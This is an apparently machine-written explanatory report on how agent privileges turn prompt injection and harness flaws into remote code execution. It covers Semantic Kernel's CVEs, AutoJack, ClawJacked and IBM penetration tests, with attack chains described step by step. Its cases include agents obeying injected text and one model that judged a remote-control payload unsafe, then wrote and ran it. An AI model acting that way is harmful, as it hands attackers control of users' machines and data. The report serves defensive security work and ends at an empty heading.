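# Remote Code Execution Through AI Agents: How Agent Privileges Change the Threat Model for Software Vulnerabilities

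## Remote code execution, browser isolation and AI agents: the basic concepts

Remote code execution (RCE) is a security failure that lets an outside attacker run code of their choosing on someone else's machine. Traditionally, the attacker had to find and exploit a flaw in the victim's software. An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing actions and carrying them out through tools, which are functions it can call to do things like read a file, open a page or run a command. An agent that can run commands already has, by design, the ability an attacker would otherwise have to gain by exploiting a flaw. If the agent also reads web pages, emails or code written by strangers, an attacker may get code to run just by writing something the agent will read.

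### From untrusted input to running code

A traditional attack starts with a program that accepts outside input, such as a web server or a document viewer. The programmer meant the input to be data, but a flaw lets some of it determine what the machine executes.

In a buffer overflow, a program copies incoming text into a fixed-size block of memory without checking the text's length. Text that is too long overwrites neighbouring memory, which may hold the address of the next instruction to run. An attacker who chooses the overflowing bytes carefully can therefore choose what runs. Command injection also lets an attacker choose what runs, but without corrupting memory. The program inserts untrusted text into a command and passes the whole string to an interpreter, which cannot distinguish the programmer's text from the untrusted text.

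Either way, the attacker's code runs with the privileges of the flawed program, so the damage it can do depends on what that program was already allowed to do. MS-ISAC's June advisory *Multiple Vulnerabilities in Google Chrome Could Allow for Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) warned that an attacker could run code as the logged-on user and then, depending on that user's rights, install programs, delete data or create new accounts. Users whose accounts had fewer rights could be less affected.

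RCE was the most common goal of attackers who exploited software flaws in 2025 before a patch was public, according to *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), which counted 90 such flaws. Roughly 35% of them were memory errors. In business software, command injection often gave attackers reliable RCE without the difficulty of a memory exploit.

Security staff track such flaws with three public schemes. A CVE number identifies a particular flaw, a CWE number gives its type, and a CVSS score rates its severity from 0 to 10. For example, an October 2026 record from the vulnerability database GCVE (2026) lists CVE-2026-104334, a remote code execution flaw in the AI application builder Langflow, as type CWE-94 (improper control of code generation) and rates it "critical", the top band of the severity scale.

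### Why opening an unknown website is normally safe

Browsers routinely run untrusted code because almost every web page includes scripts. Franziska Roesner, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, recalls that in the 1990s visiting a bad site could be enough to expose a user to attack, whereas today "you can safely visit just about any website". Most of that change comes from two protections, one for the user's machine and one for the user's interactions with other sites.

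A sandbox protects the machine by enforcing limits on which files, network addresses and system functions a process can reach. *Sandbox*, the design document for Chromium, the open-source project on which Google builds Chrome, starts from the premise that nobody can reason about how a program that large will behave on every possible input. The developers therefore set out to guarantee what code can and cannot do whatever its input, and they treat sandboxed code as malicious almost from the moment it starts.

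Chrome splits itself into separate processes. Renderer processes do the risky work of interpreting pages and running their scripts. On Windows, a renderer can open almost nothing on the disk by itself, cannot read the clipboard and cannot start other programs. For anything more, it must send a request to the privileged browser process, which checks the request against a policy and either carries it out or refuses it. The browser process sets that policy before the renderer starts, and the policy cannot change while the renderer is running.

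A sandbox of this kind does little to protect the user's bank account, because the bank session is inside the browser with the hostile page. The same-origin policy, which browsers have had since 1995, protects the session by stopping one website from reading or changing another's content. Two pages have the same origin only if their scheme (http or https), host name and port all match. In an example from W3C's *Same Origin Policy*, a page loaded over http cannot read a page from the same host loaded over https. The rule mainly restricts reading. A site may still embed an image or a script from elsewhere, an exception that web.dev's *same origin policy* describes as mostly a historical artifact.

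For years, Chrome often put pages from different sites into one renderer and relied on that renderer to keep them apart, so an attacker who took it over could bypass that separation. Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document* describes the fix, which gives each site its own sandboxed process. Desktop Chrome has done this for all sites since version 67. Chrome on Android does so only for sites where the user logs in, to save memory.

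### Why attackers need a chain

Suppose an attacker finds a flaw in the code that runs scripts and takes over a renderer. This is already code execution, but only in one process, which cannot open the user's files and contains pages from one site. According to Chromium's *Threat Model And Defenses Against Compromised Renderers*, other sites' cookies, saved passwords and page contents should still be out of reach, as should the address bar and permissions such as microphone access. To reach the rest of the machine, the attacker needs at least one more flaw, in the browser process, the graphics process or the operating system.

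Vulnerability records reflect this. One recent Chrome flaw on Debian's list, CVE-2026-121033, was useful only to an attacker "who had compromised the renderer process". There are exceptions, such as a flaw on the same list that let a crafted page read memory outside the sandbox without that condition. But a full compromise usually takes a lot of work. *Journey to Root, Episode I*, from the security firm Calif, describes a 2026 Chrome exploit chain that required five flaws and three months of part-time work, even with AI help.

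Charrier and colleagues found that browsers accounted for less than 10% of the flaws exploited before a patch was available in 2025, well below their share in 2021 and 2022. They take this as a sign that browser hardening works, but add that attackers have also become better at hiding, so part of the decline may be due to defenders missing more attacks.

### How an agent turns text into actions

Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, describe agents as AI models that act for a user by "calling tools in a loop". The model is only one part of the product. Around it sits the harness, the ordinary software that builds the model's input, runs its tool calls and enforces permissions. One turn of the loop goes like this:

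1. The user gives an instruction, for example to summarise issue 7745 in a software project's public list of bugs and requests.
2. The harness assembles the context, meaning everything the model will read on this turn: the developer's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the user's request and the results of earlier steps.
3. The model produces output. This may be an answer for the user or a tool call, which is a piece of text in an agreed format that names a tool and its inputs.
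4. The harness reads the tool call, applies whatever permission rules it has (some harnesses ask the user to approve certain actions) and runs the tool.
5. The harness adds the result, here the text of issue 7745, to the context. The loop then returns to step 2 until the model gives a final answer.

The user's privileges become relevant at step 4. A language model only produces text, so it cannot delete a file by itself. But the harness is a program that runs under an account, which on a personal computer is usually the user's own. Unless the harness is confined, the commands it runs can access whatever the user can, including source code, password files and the keys to company servers. The operating system treats a command that the model produced the same way as one that the user typed. In an agentic browser, which is a web browser with a built-in agent, the agent may be able to act on every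 site where the user is logged in, and so may carry information between sites that the same-origin policy is meant to keep separate.

### Instructions and data in one stream

By step 5 of the loop, the context contains text from the user and text from whoever wrote issue 7745. The model reads both as a single sequence. The harness can add markers to show which text came from whom, and developers train models to prioritize the user's words over a web page's. This training makes the model more likely to do so but doesn't guarantee it.

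Modern processors let an operating system mark a region of memory as writable or executable but not both, so bytes that arrive as data cannot run as code. This does not stop every memory attack, but the processor enforces the rule every time. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that training a model to treat some text as non-executable, by contrast, works only with some probability, which depends on input that the attacker helps to write. Even if the training works 99% of the time, an attacker can search for inputs that fall in the other 1%.

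Prompt injection exploits this opening. An attacker places text in content the agent reads, and the model treats it as an instruction, against the user's intent. The text might be in a web page, an email, a bug report or a comment in source code, and it may be invisible to a human reader. The attacker doesn't need to understand memory layouts and can often write the text in ordinary English.

An agent that ignored every instruction in outside content would be much less useful, because it needs to follow some of them. If issue 7745 depends on another issue, a good agent reads that one too. If a tool's documentation specifies the order of its inputs, the agent should follow it. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that the difference between this desirable behaviour and prompt injection lies in where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task. They compare the problem to dynamic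 code loading, in which a running program fetches more code and executes it. Web pages do this constantly, and browsers can manage it because they can generally identify the address each script came from and confine it accordingly. Agents don't have an equally reliable way to trace where an instruction came from or to confine it.

The same paper compares several attacks on agents to code injection after a buffer overflow. The comparison is a fair description of the result, since in both cases untrusted data ends up directing the system. It is less helpful for finding a fix, because prompt injection has no faulty line of code that a programmer can correct, as a buffer overflow does.

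### Least privilege and the confused deputy

If nobody can guarantee that an agent will ignore hostile text, the next best defense is to limit what the agent can do if it follows that text. In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege, under which every program and every user should have only the privileges that the job requires. An agent asked to comment on issue 7745 needs only to open that issue and write in its comment box, so it should not have access to the rest of the site or to the user's other accounts.

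This principle is hard to apply to agents. The developer of a phone app knows what the app is for and can request permissions to match. An agent's job can change with each instruction from the user, so the right permissions are unknown until the task arrives, and the next task may need different ones. It is easier to give the agent broad standing access than to adjust its permissions for each task.

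Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes how broad access caused a problem at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. The compiler kept usage statistics in a file in a system directory, so the company gave it permission to write files there. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the operating system checked the compiler's permission instead and allowed the write. The debugging output overwrote the billing information.

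A confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. According to Hardy, the fault was that the compiler drew authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the company's licence, and had no way to specify which one to use for a given file. The debugging code was correct when written, but became dangerous when somebody added the licence.

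UT Austin's lecture slides on the case, *Confused Deputy*, attribute the problem to too much ambient authority, meaning privileges a program can use because of the account it runs under, without naming them for each action. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. The user must give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and a user with no right to write to the billing file cannot provide one for it.

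An agent running under its user's account is the same kind of deputy, but worse in one respect. The compiler's programmers knew which write served the company and which served the user, but had no way to express this to the operating system. In an agent, instructions from the user and from a stranger reach the model as text in the same stream, and the model has to infer which is which. Giving the agent narrower capabilities limits the damage when the model misidentifies the source, but such errors will still sometimes occur.

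### Three failures that share the name "agent RCE"

News reports and security advisories use "agent RCE" for failures with different causes and different repairs. It is worth keeping three of them apart.

One is *a classic flaw reached through the model*. A program passes the model's output, without proper checks, to a component that executes it. Programmers have known this kind of flaw for decades, and the model is just the route by which hostile input arrives. Christodorescu and colleagues recount a case in which an uploaded file led the DeepSeek chatbot to output a script. The victim's browser ran the script as though it belonged to DeepSeek's own site, and the attacker gained access to the victim's account. This is RCE only in a loose sense, because the script ran inside the browser and not directly on the machine, but the pattern is the same when the component is a command interpreter.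 The developer's mistake was to trust model output, and the fix is to handle it like any other untrusted input.

In *tool misuse through prompt injection*, the attacker's text causes the model to call a tool that the agent legitimately has, and the harness runs it. Every component may be working as its programmers intended. For example, the coding agent Devin had a tool for making a test server reachable from the internet. A malicious web page got the agent to start a server that exposed its whole file system, then use the tool to make that server public. Misuse of a tool that runs commands is RCE, but if the tool can only search and send email, the result is data theft, and calling it RCE is confusing. A simple patch seldom fixes the problem. Someone has to limit what the tool can do, confine the agent or require approval before the action, and each of these makes the agent less useful.

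An attacker can exploit *a harness flaw* without persuading the model to do anything. For example, a harness might run a command from a project's settings file as soon as the user opens the project, or accept commands over a network connection without checking who sent them. The attacker's input never has to pass through the model, so even perfect resistance to prompt injection would not help. Developers can patch these flaws like any other software bug, but they matter more than they would elsewhere because of the access a harness tends to have.

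Real incidents can fit more than one of these categories. In Amp, a coding agent from Sourcegraph, prompt injection could lead the agent to edit the settings that governed its own permissions. This counts as tool misuse because the injected instructions led the agent to use a legitimate file-editing tool. But Christodorescu and colleagues propose a fix in the harness, which would keep security settings where the agent cannot write to them and require a person's approval for any change.

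## Microsoft Semantic Kernel: when model output reaches an interpreter or the file system

On 7 May 2026, Microsoft described two flaws that its researchers had found in Semantic Kernel, its open-source framework for building agents. Developers use such a framework as a ready-made harness, so a mistake in it can affect every application built on it. Both flaws let an attacker use prompt injection to run code on the machine hosting the agent. Microsoft fixed them with ordinary software changes, without changing the model.

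### From a hotel search to running code

CVE-2026-26030 was in the Python version of Semantic Kernel. To demonstrate it, Microsoft's researchers built a small hotel-finding agent. They kept the hotel records in the framework's In-Memory Vector Store and gave the model a search function with a "city" parameter. A normal search went like this:

1. The user asks for hotels in Paris.
2. The model produces a call to the search function, with "Paris" as the city.
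3. The framework builds a filter to discard hotels elsewhere. It does so by inserting the word "Paris" into the text of a short Python expression that checks each record's city.
4. The framework hands this text to Python's evaluator, which runs it as code.
5. The framework ranks the remaining hotels by how well they match the request.

The mistake is in step 3, which allows command injection through the model. A "city" value containing Python syntax could add its own code. In Microsoft's demonstration, one prompt opened the calculator on the machine running the agent, a harmless stand-in for any program an attacker might choose to run.

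To carry out an attack, the attacker had to get text in front of the agent, which is possible with most useful agents because they read something that a stranger wrote. The agent also had to use the framework's search plugin with the in-memory store and its default filter, which rules out many deployments.

An attacker could exploit the flaw without involving a model. In a March entry in its security update catalogue, Microsoft (2026) described an attacker who sends a crafted filter value to an application that accepts such values over the network. The attacker's code would then run on the server with the application's permissions.

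### Why a list of forbidden names failed

The framework's developers had foreseen the danger and added three safeguards, but Microsoft's researchers got past all of them. The framework parsed each filter before evaluating it and rejected anything other than a single small function. It also rejected any filter that contained a name from a list of dangerous ones, and it ran the rest without Python's usual built-in functions.

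A list of forbidden names protects a program only if the list's author has thought of every name that could cause harm. Python is flexible enough that there are usually several ways to perform the same operation, and an attacker needs only one that the author missed.

Version 1.39.4 fixes the flaw with an allowlist. According to Microsoft, a filter may now contain only approved kinds of expression, such as comparisons, arithmetic and fixed values, and may call only approved functions. The only free-standing name it can use is the one for the record being checked. The framework therefore rejects constructs the developers overlooked, which the old check would have let through. It also keeps a list of dangerous attributes as an extra layer of protection.

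The February advisory, reproduced in GitLab's *Microsoft Semantic Kernel InMemoryVectorStore filter functionality vulnerable to remote code execution* (2026), describes a narrower change that blocks dangerous attribute names. It also advises against using the in-memory store in production. Release notes on NewReleases show that version 1.39.2 had already "inversed the filter logic" for in-memory stores, so Microsoft may have introduced the allowlist in stages. Operators need version 1.39.4 or later.

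### Crossing a sandbox with a file-transfer tool

CVE-2026-25592 involved a plugin that lets an agent run Python code in sandboxes in Microsoft's cloud. Each sandbox has its own file system, and code inside it cannot access the host, the machine where the agent process runs. To move files in and out of the sandbox, the plugin includes upload and download functions, which run on the host.

In the .NET version, a developer had accidentally given the download function a label that made the framework offer it to the model as a tool. The model could choose all the function's inputs, including where on the host to save the file, and nothing checked that location. Injected text could lead the agent to create a script in the sandbox and then save it on the host, in a folder whose contents Windows runs when the user next signs in.

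Because of a misplaced label, the attacker didn't need the second flaw that browser exploits usually need to escape a sandbox. The sandbox worked throughout. It restricts the code inside it, and that code never wrote to the host. The download function wrote the file from outside the sandbox with the agent process's own permissions, as it was built to do. It was a confused deputy, like the Tymshare compiler in Hardy's paper.

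In both the Python and .NET versions, the upload function accepted any path on the host, so injected text could get the agent to copy private keys or passwords into the sandbox. This flaw may be why GitHub's *Semantic Kernel has Arbitrary File Write via AI Agent Function Calling* (2026) lists Python versions before 1.39.3 as affected, along with .NET versions before 1.71.0. Microsoft's May post mentions only the .NET versions in its instructions for checking for the vulnerability.

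In version 1.71.0 Microsoft removed the label, so the model can no longer see or call the download function, which is enough to break the attack. For developers whose own code calls the function, Microsoft added a check that works out the full path of the destination and compares it with a list of permitted directories. The similar check on uploads is opt-in, so it doesn't protect developers who don't know about it.

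GitHub's advisory also suggested that users who could not upgrade write a function invocation filter that rejects unapproved paths. According to Microsoft (2024), these filters run each time the framework invokes a function. Because the filter is ordinary code outside the model, injected text cannot change its rules.

### Investigating the time before the patch

Upgrading fixes the vulnerability, but an attacker may already have exploited it. For CVE-2026-26030, Microsoft advises operators to determine how long each deployment was vulnerable, from when an affected version was installed until it was upgraded to 1.39.4 or later. They should then search the host's records for that period. Warning signs include unexpected programs started by the agent process, unfamiliar outbound connections and changes that would let an attacker keep access. Operators who find such signs should assume that an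 attacker controlled the host, replace every credential the agent could access and check which other systems it could reach.

This is good advice, but the search queries Microsoft published with it cover only the previous 30 days. The patch had been available since February, so an operator who installed it promptly and then ran the queries unchanged on 7 May would have searched only a period when the deployment was already patched.

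No public record from early 2026 shows real attacks using either flaw. In its March entry, Microsoft said it knew of no exploitation of CVE-2026-26030 and thought exploitation unlikely. MITRE's *Semantic Kernel has an Arbitrary File Write via AI Agent Function Calling* (2026) includes a February assessment of the file-transfer flaw by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which also found no exploitation. Both assessments predate the May post, which explained the attacks in detail.

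### Is the model a security boundary?

Microsoft concludes from the two cases that a language model "is not a security boundary" and that developers must treat any tool parameter the model can influence as attacker-controlled.

The second half is a good rule for what programmers can safely assume when they write tools, and especially frameworks, because they rarely know what an agent will end up reading. It is too strong as a literal claim, since no attacker can control anything if the agent reads only its owner's words.

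The same pattern occurs outside Microsoft's software. Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, collected 2,888 vulnerability records for 230 open-source AI components and found 41 that an attacker could exploit only through a model's behaviour. In 20, the software executed code or expressions that the model had generated, as in the hotel search. In another seven, the model chose a tool or its inputs for a privileged action, as with the download function. In one of the paper's examples, Langroid, another agent framework, evaluated an expression that the model had put in a query plan.

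Forty-one is a small share of 2,888, even allowing for the doubtful cases the researchers left out. Most flaws in AI software have nothing to do with what the model does. Similarly, *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) surveyed 295 GitHub advisories and found that injection flaws were the largest group and that no new, model-specific type of coding error had emerged. Microsoft's rule therefore extends the old principle of never trusting outside input to the model, which programmers tend to think of as part of their own system. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), an audit of agent source code, likewise proposes that code analyzers trace the inputs a model supplies to its tools, just as they already trace what visitors type into a website.

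*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) explains that untrusted text can affect the model's choice without appearing in the result. A hotel review that mentions the capital of Italy could lead the model to search for "Rome", a word that the review never uses. Relaxing the rule to check only parameters that contain text copied from an outside source would miss such cases.

The rule does not define a test for acceptable input. A program can check a city against a list of cities, or a path against a list of directories, but it has no such list for the body of an email. Even a perfect check on the city would not stop an attacker from sending the user to the wrong city.

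### Which remedy carries over from SQL injection

Microsoft compares its two flaws to those in early web applications, which put visitors' input directly into database commands written in SQL. A visitor who typed SQL into a name field could change the command and read or alter the whole database. The lasting remedy was the parameterised query, in which the application sends the database a command with placeholders and supplies the visitor's input separately, so that the database never interprets the input as an instruction.

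This remedy carries over to the hotel search. The word "Paris" should reach the filter as a value to compare with, never as part of text that Python will interpret. Semantic Kernel once had filters of roughly this kind. In the examples Microsoft (2025) gave when announcing a new search interface, the old interface took the field name and the value as separate arguments, while the new one took a Python expression. The problem came from assembling that expression as text around a value from the model, not from expressions that developers write in the source code. Microsoft's fix keeps the expressions and restricts what they can contain, which is closer to inspecting a SQL command very strictly than to parameterising it.

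In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre argued that the comparison with SQL injection is dangerous because it leads experienced web developers to expect a complete fix. A database query can use placeholders to keep data separate from instructions, but a prompt has no equivalent. David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and thinks prompt injection may never have a full remedy.

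The two views are compatible because they concern different points in the system. David C is right that nobody can reliably separate instructions from data where outside text enters the model. But parameters and allowlists still work as well as before where the model's output enters an interpreter or a file system, because that part of the system is ordinary software.

These flaws are not always easy to fix, however. Ma and colleagues tested 20 combinations of AI repair agent and model on the flaws they had collected. The success rate was on average 10.8 percentage points lower for flaws involving the model than for conventional ones. On average, 72.3% of the patches they analysed either passed only the security tests and broke the feature, or passed only the functional tests and left the vulnerability open.

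When a tool is meant to run code, even the second point offers no way to separate instructions from data, because the input is a program. The developer can only decide where the program runs and what it can reach. David C suggests planning for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools, and relying on safeguards that do not depend on the model's judgement. If the model cannot call the Semantic Kernel plugin's file-transfer functions, the worst case is hostile code running in an isolated sandbox with access to whatever files the application has put there. Many organisations could accept that risk. If it is still too high, David C says the job may not suit a language model.

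### The same weaknesses in proprietary agents

Most of the frameworks in which researchers have found such flaws, including Semantic Kernel, have public code. Forkast's *Agent Frameworks Fail Security Boundary Test* reports that in August 2026 the security company Check Point disclosed 11 vulnerabilities in six of these frameworks, including LangChain and Google's Agent Development Kit. Companies with formal security reviews might do better with products whose code they keep private.

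Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) give some evidence against this in *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*. In 2025, their team at IBM Research carried out penetration tests (authorised attacks to find weaknesses) on two proprietary agent systems, which they do not name.

The first was an assistant for fixing bugs reported as GitHub issues. When a repository's owner tagged an issue, the assistant copied the repository, read the issue and its comments, and proposed a fix. The testers had the source code and an isolated copy of the service, though they say a determined outsider could have worked out much the same information. Among other things, they asked what someone could do with permission to open issues but not to change code.

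When an error report in an issue contradicted the code, the assistant often followed the report, so a false report could distort the proposed repair. A malicious issue could also cause arbitrary code to run on the servers hosting the assistant. The developers had restricted its terminal tool to approved commands, but some of those commands could start other programs. From those servers, the testers reached internal storage that held copies of other repositories.

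The main repair in Semantic Kernel was an allowlist of comparisons and arithmetic, which can do very little. The allowlist here failed because it permitted entire programs, each with many features. The assistant's developers had chosen those programs largely because agents often used them in benchmark tests.

The developers had also relied on human approval. They told the testers that users who tag an issue are "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". But an issue could contain instructions hidden from the owner that the assistant could still read. Existing security monitoring also raised no alarm, because the malicious activity came from a trusted internal service.

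The second product was a platform on which customers built and published their own chatbots. Customers were allowed to run Python there, so the testers' ability to do so means little. The weakness was in the container, which had no limits on outbound connections, held certificates and the addresses of internal services, and kept data that one customer's session might leave for another's. When the testers asked for code that would give them remote control of the container, the model identified the code as potentially unsafe, then wrote and ran it anyway, which clearly illustrates Microsoft's rule. A debugging feature also let customers run their own tools without involving the model, so a more cautious model would not have protected the platform.

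These two products show that closed code and formal review do not keep these flaws out, although two products chosen by one team cannot show whether proprietary agents are safer than open-source ones on average. Eykholt and colleagues add that proprietary agents often borrow from open-source projects or start as copies of them. The first assistant ran on open models from 2025. A current model might resist more of the injected instructions, but it would not fix a badly isolated container.

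The same team reviewed the February 2026 code of OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal assistant, to see whether security had improved. They found layered defences, including containers for running tools and allowlists in many places, but the rules were complicated enough that users could easily misconfigure them. By default, OpenClaw's main session still ran outside any sandbox, with the user's privileges and access to OpenClaw's own code and settings.

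## AutoJack and ClawJacked: when local services trust whatever runs on the same machine

Many developer tools, and many agents that run with their user's privileges, use a small server on the user's computer to accept commands from other programs there. In 2026, researchers showed in two separate products that a web page could reach and control such a server. The AutoJack attack used a page in a browser that an agent was operating. In ClawJacked, the page was in the user's own browser, and the server controlled an agent.

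### Why local services skip the password

Every computer has a loopback address, or localhost, which MDN's *Local network access* defines as accessible only on the device itself. Other machines cannot connect to a server that listens only on localhost, so developers tend to assume that any connection comes from the machine's owner. That assumption lets a tool's command-line program, desktop app and dashboard all connect without asking the user to log in each time.

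This assumption is unsafe because the browser also runs on the user's machine, and it executes scripts that strangers wrote. The same-origin policy lets a page from any site try to open a WebSocket (a persistent two-way connection) to localhost. The browser attaches an Origin header naming the page's site, but it leaves the server to decide whether to refuse the connection, as OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3483* (2026) explains.

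A well-designed server therefore checks the header and rejects requests from unfamiliar sites. This protects against an ordinary malicious website, because a script cannot change the header the browser attaches.

But the header only identifies a website, and most programs other than browsers don't send it. ConduitMCP is a library for servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. It accepts requests without the header because, according to its documentation, the attack that the check guards against needs a browser, and browsers always attach the header to requests from other sites. An origin check like this can keep websites out, but the server still needs another way to verify that a caller is its owner.

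### AutoJack: three weaknesses in one connection

On 18 June 2026, Microsoft disclosed AutoJack, a chain of weaknesses its researchers had found in AutoGen Studio, a graphical interface for trying out agents built with Microsoft Research's AutoGen framework. Microsoft's project page, *AutoGen Studio*, describes the interface as a research prototype and warns against using it in production.

Developers give these agents tools by connecting MCP servers, some of which are local programs that AutoGen Studio has to start. Development versions accepted requests to start them over a WebSocket on localhost, which had three weaknesses:

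- **Origin check (CWE-1385).** The server accepted only connections whose Origin header named localhost. Microsoft found that this did not keep out a page that an agent on the same machine had opened.
- **Missing authentication (CWE-306).** The application's login code skipped MCP addresses because its authors expected the WebSocket handler to check credentials itself, and the handler never did. Developers who turned on login protected the rest of the application but not this connection.
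- **Unchecked command parameter (CWE-78).** The request specified which program to start, and AutoGen Studio started it without checking that it was an MCP server. This turned access to the connection into remote code execution.

To demonstrate the chain, Microsoft's researchers built a small agent that summarises web pages and asked it to summarise a page they controlled. The agent's browser loaded the page, and a script on the page connected to AutoGen Studio, which opened the calculator under the developer's account.

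The model did not have to follow any instruction on the page. An attacker could use prompt injection to send the agent there, but the attack would also work if a user pasted in the address. Microsoft says its prompt-injection filter could catch the injected text but would not intercept the script once the page had loaded. The flaws were in the harness, and the agent let the page reach them by loading it.

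The maintainers changed AutoGen Studio to store the program's details on the server beforehand, under a random identifier, instead of taking the program's name from the WebSocket request. The server refuses any connection that gives an unknown identifier. Requests to MCP addresses now also go through the normal login code.

### What an origin check can establish about an agent's browser

Microsoft's explanation of the failed origin check is incomplete. It says the agent is a process on the workstation, so anything the agent loads "inherits the localhost identity". But the user's own browser is also a process on the workstation, and Microsoft says the check would have stopped a malicious page there. Microsoft also says a script's origin in the agent's browser is whatever page the agent navigated to. That would be the attacker's site, which the server should have refused. The demonstration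 worked, but Microsoft's post does not reconcile these statements.

The broader argument holds despite this gap. An origin check depends on an ordinary browser accurately reporting where a page came from. Agents often fetch pages or run code with other tools, which don't have to report an origin in the same way. Even an accurate header would show only which page sent the request, not whether the machine's owner chose that page or a stranger's text led the agent to it. Developers could mostly ignore this difference when only people operated browsers, because the person at the keyboard was normally the owner.

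### Did a published package contain the AutoJack flaw?

Microsoft says the affected code "was never included in a Python Package Index (PyPI) release". PyPI is the public site from which most developers install Python software. Microsoft's researchers checked version 0.4.2.2, the current stable release, and found no trace of the MCP connection in its 55 Python files.

The Hacker News inspected two other builds on PyPI, the pre-releases 0.4.3.dev1 and 0.4.3.dev2, and found the vulnerable code in both.

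The package record supports The Hacker News's account. The *autogenstudio* page on pepy.tech, which tracks PyPI downloads, lists the latest version as 0.4.3.dev2, released on 23 July 2025. The project's history dates the hardening to 11 March 2026, more than seven months later, so that build cannot include it. These dates do not prove that the build contained the flaw, but The Hacker News inspected it, while Microsoft reports inspecting only the stable version. Microsoft's statement is correct for stable releases but not for PyPI as a whole.

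Microsoft's post contains a hint of the mistake. It describes the login code's exemption for MCP addresses as part of "the version on PyPI", but Microsoft's search of the stable package found no mention of those addresses. The researchers may have taken that code from a pre-release.

Probably few people were exposed. Python's installer skips pre-releases unless the user asks for one, and neither pre-release was among the eight most downloaded versions in the quarter that pepy.tech covers. The eighth had about 1,700 downloads, including automated ones, so each pre-release had at most about that many that quarter. Developers who built AutoGen Studio from its public source code before the fix were also exposed. Microsoft reported no real attacks.

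When The Hacker News published its findings, nobody had withdrawn the two builds from PyPI or released a patched version there. Anyone using either build should switch to one made from the project's source code at commit b047730 or later.

### ClawJacked: the agent as the privileged service

OpenClaw, the personal assistant whose code the IBM team reviewed, runs on the user's computer and can send messages, manage a calendar, browse the web and run commands. It was previously called Clawdbot and then MoltBot. Users can give it full access to their system or confine it to a sandbox, according to Privacy Guides' *"ClawJacked" Vulnerability Allows Malicious Websites to Take Control of OpenClaw* (2026). OpenClaw gained over 100,000 GitHub stars in five days, and many employers don't know their developers have installed it.

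Its central component is the gateway, a WebSocket server that manages conversations with the agent, stores its settings and checks who may connect. Other devices, such as a phone or a second computer, can register with the gateway and give it more abilities, including running commands, reading contacts or using a camera.

Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026), published on 26 February, describes how a website could take control of this gateway. Unlike the MCP connection in AutoGen Studio, the gateway did require a password or a long random token. But it listened on localhost by default, and its developers had relaxed several protections for local connections:

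- It did not check the origin of some types of client.
- It did not limit, or even record, failed password attempts from the same machine.
- It approved new devices automatically if they connected locally, where it would otherwise have asked the user.

Each exemption would be reasonable if only the owner's programs could connect from localhost, but a script on a web page could connect too. Oasis found that such a script could guess hundreds of passwords per second. It could try a list of common passwords in under a second and a large dictionary in minutes, and the user would see nothing unusual.

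Guessing the password gave an attacker administrator access to the gateway. Oasis demonstrated the attack up to the point of exchanging messages with the user's agent from an unrelated website. The attacker could then have told the agent to search the user's private messages for credentials or run commands on any connected device. Oasis considers this equivalent to a full compromise of a developer's workstation, given a typical setup.

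This attack does not need prompt injection either, because the gateway would have passed the attacker's messages to the model as if they came from the owner. Even a model that always put its user's instructions first would have obeyed them.

OpenClaw's maintainers rated the flaw high severity and fixed it within 24 hours. Their advisory, OSV's *GHSA-jmmg-jqc7-5qf4* (2026), lists versions up to 2026.2.24 as affected and 2026.2.25 as the first patched version, and NVD's *CVE-2026-32025 Detail* gives the same cutoff. The fix removed all three exemptions for connections from web pages, except those from OpenClaw's own web interfaces, where checks already applied or automatic approval is still useful.

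The maintainers call the flaw "serious, but conditional". The user had to open a malicious page, and the gateway had to use a password that the attacker could feasibly guess. A gateway with a long random token was not vulnerable to this attack. Oasis's claim that any website could take over a developer's agent is therefore too broad, although people often choose weak passwords, particularly for a service they believe nobody else can reach.

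### Two directions of attack

In AutoJack, the agent carried web content to a privileged local service, whereas in ClawJacked the agent was the privileged local service and the user's browser carried the content to it. Preventing an agent from opening unfamiliar pages would therefore have blocked AutoJack as Microsoft demonstrated it, but not ClawJacked, because OpenClaw never opened the page.

There is more evidence for the ClawJacked direction. OpenClaw had already fixed a related flaw in version 2026.2.1. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-28458* (2026), an optional service that connects the agent to the user's browser accepted local connections without authentication, which let websites steal the cookies that keep users logged in to other sites. GitLab's *Microsoft Playwright MCP Server vulnerable to DNS Rebinding Attack* describes a similar flaw in a server that lets agents control a browser.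 Versions before 0.0.40 did not validate the origin of incoming connections, so a malicious site could use the server's tools.

The official Python toolkit for MCP had the same omission in an outdated type of WebSocket connection. Few developers are likely to have used it, because they had to set it up themselves. GitLab lists the flaw as CVE-2026-59950 and version 1.28.1 as the fix. Upgrading makes the origin check available, but developers still have to turn it on. The toolkit's second major version removes this type of connection.

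AutoJack, by contrast, is one demonstration against a prototype. Microsoft expects the same pattern wherever a powerful local tool relies on a localhost check and its user also runs an agent that browses the web. This forecast is plausible because such tools and agents are both common on developers' machines.

Browsers have begun to close the route that ClawJacked used. Chrome for Developers' *Chrome 147* (2026) announced that, from 7 April, Chrome would ask the user before a website could open a WebSocket to a local address. Chromium's *Intent to Ship* (2026) had set out the plan a week before Oasis disclosed ClawJacked, so the change was not a response to the disclosure. *Intent to Ship* recorded no position at that time from the developers of the Firefox and Safari engines.

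The prompt would give a ClawJacked victim a chance to refuse the connection. It is less clear how much it would help with an agent's browser, which may have no visible window and nobody watching. OSV's advisory on the Python toolkit warns that such prompts do not replace server-side validation.

### Authentication, allowlists and a separate identity

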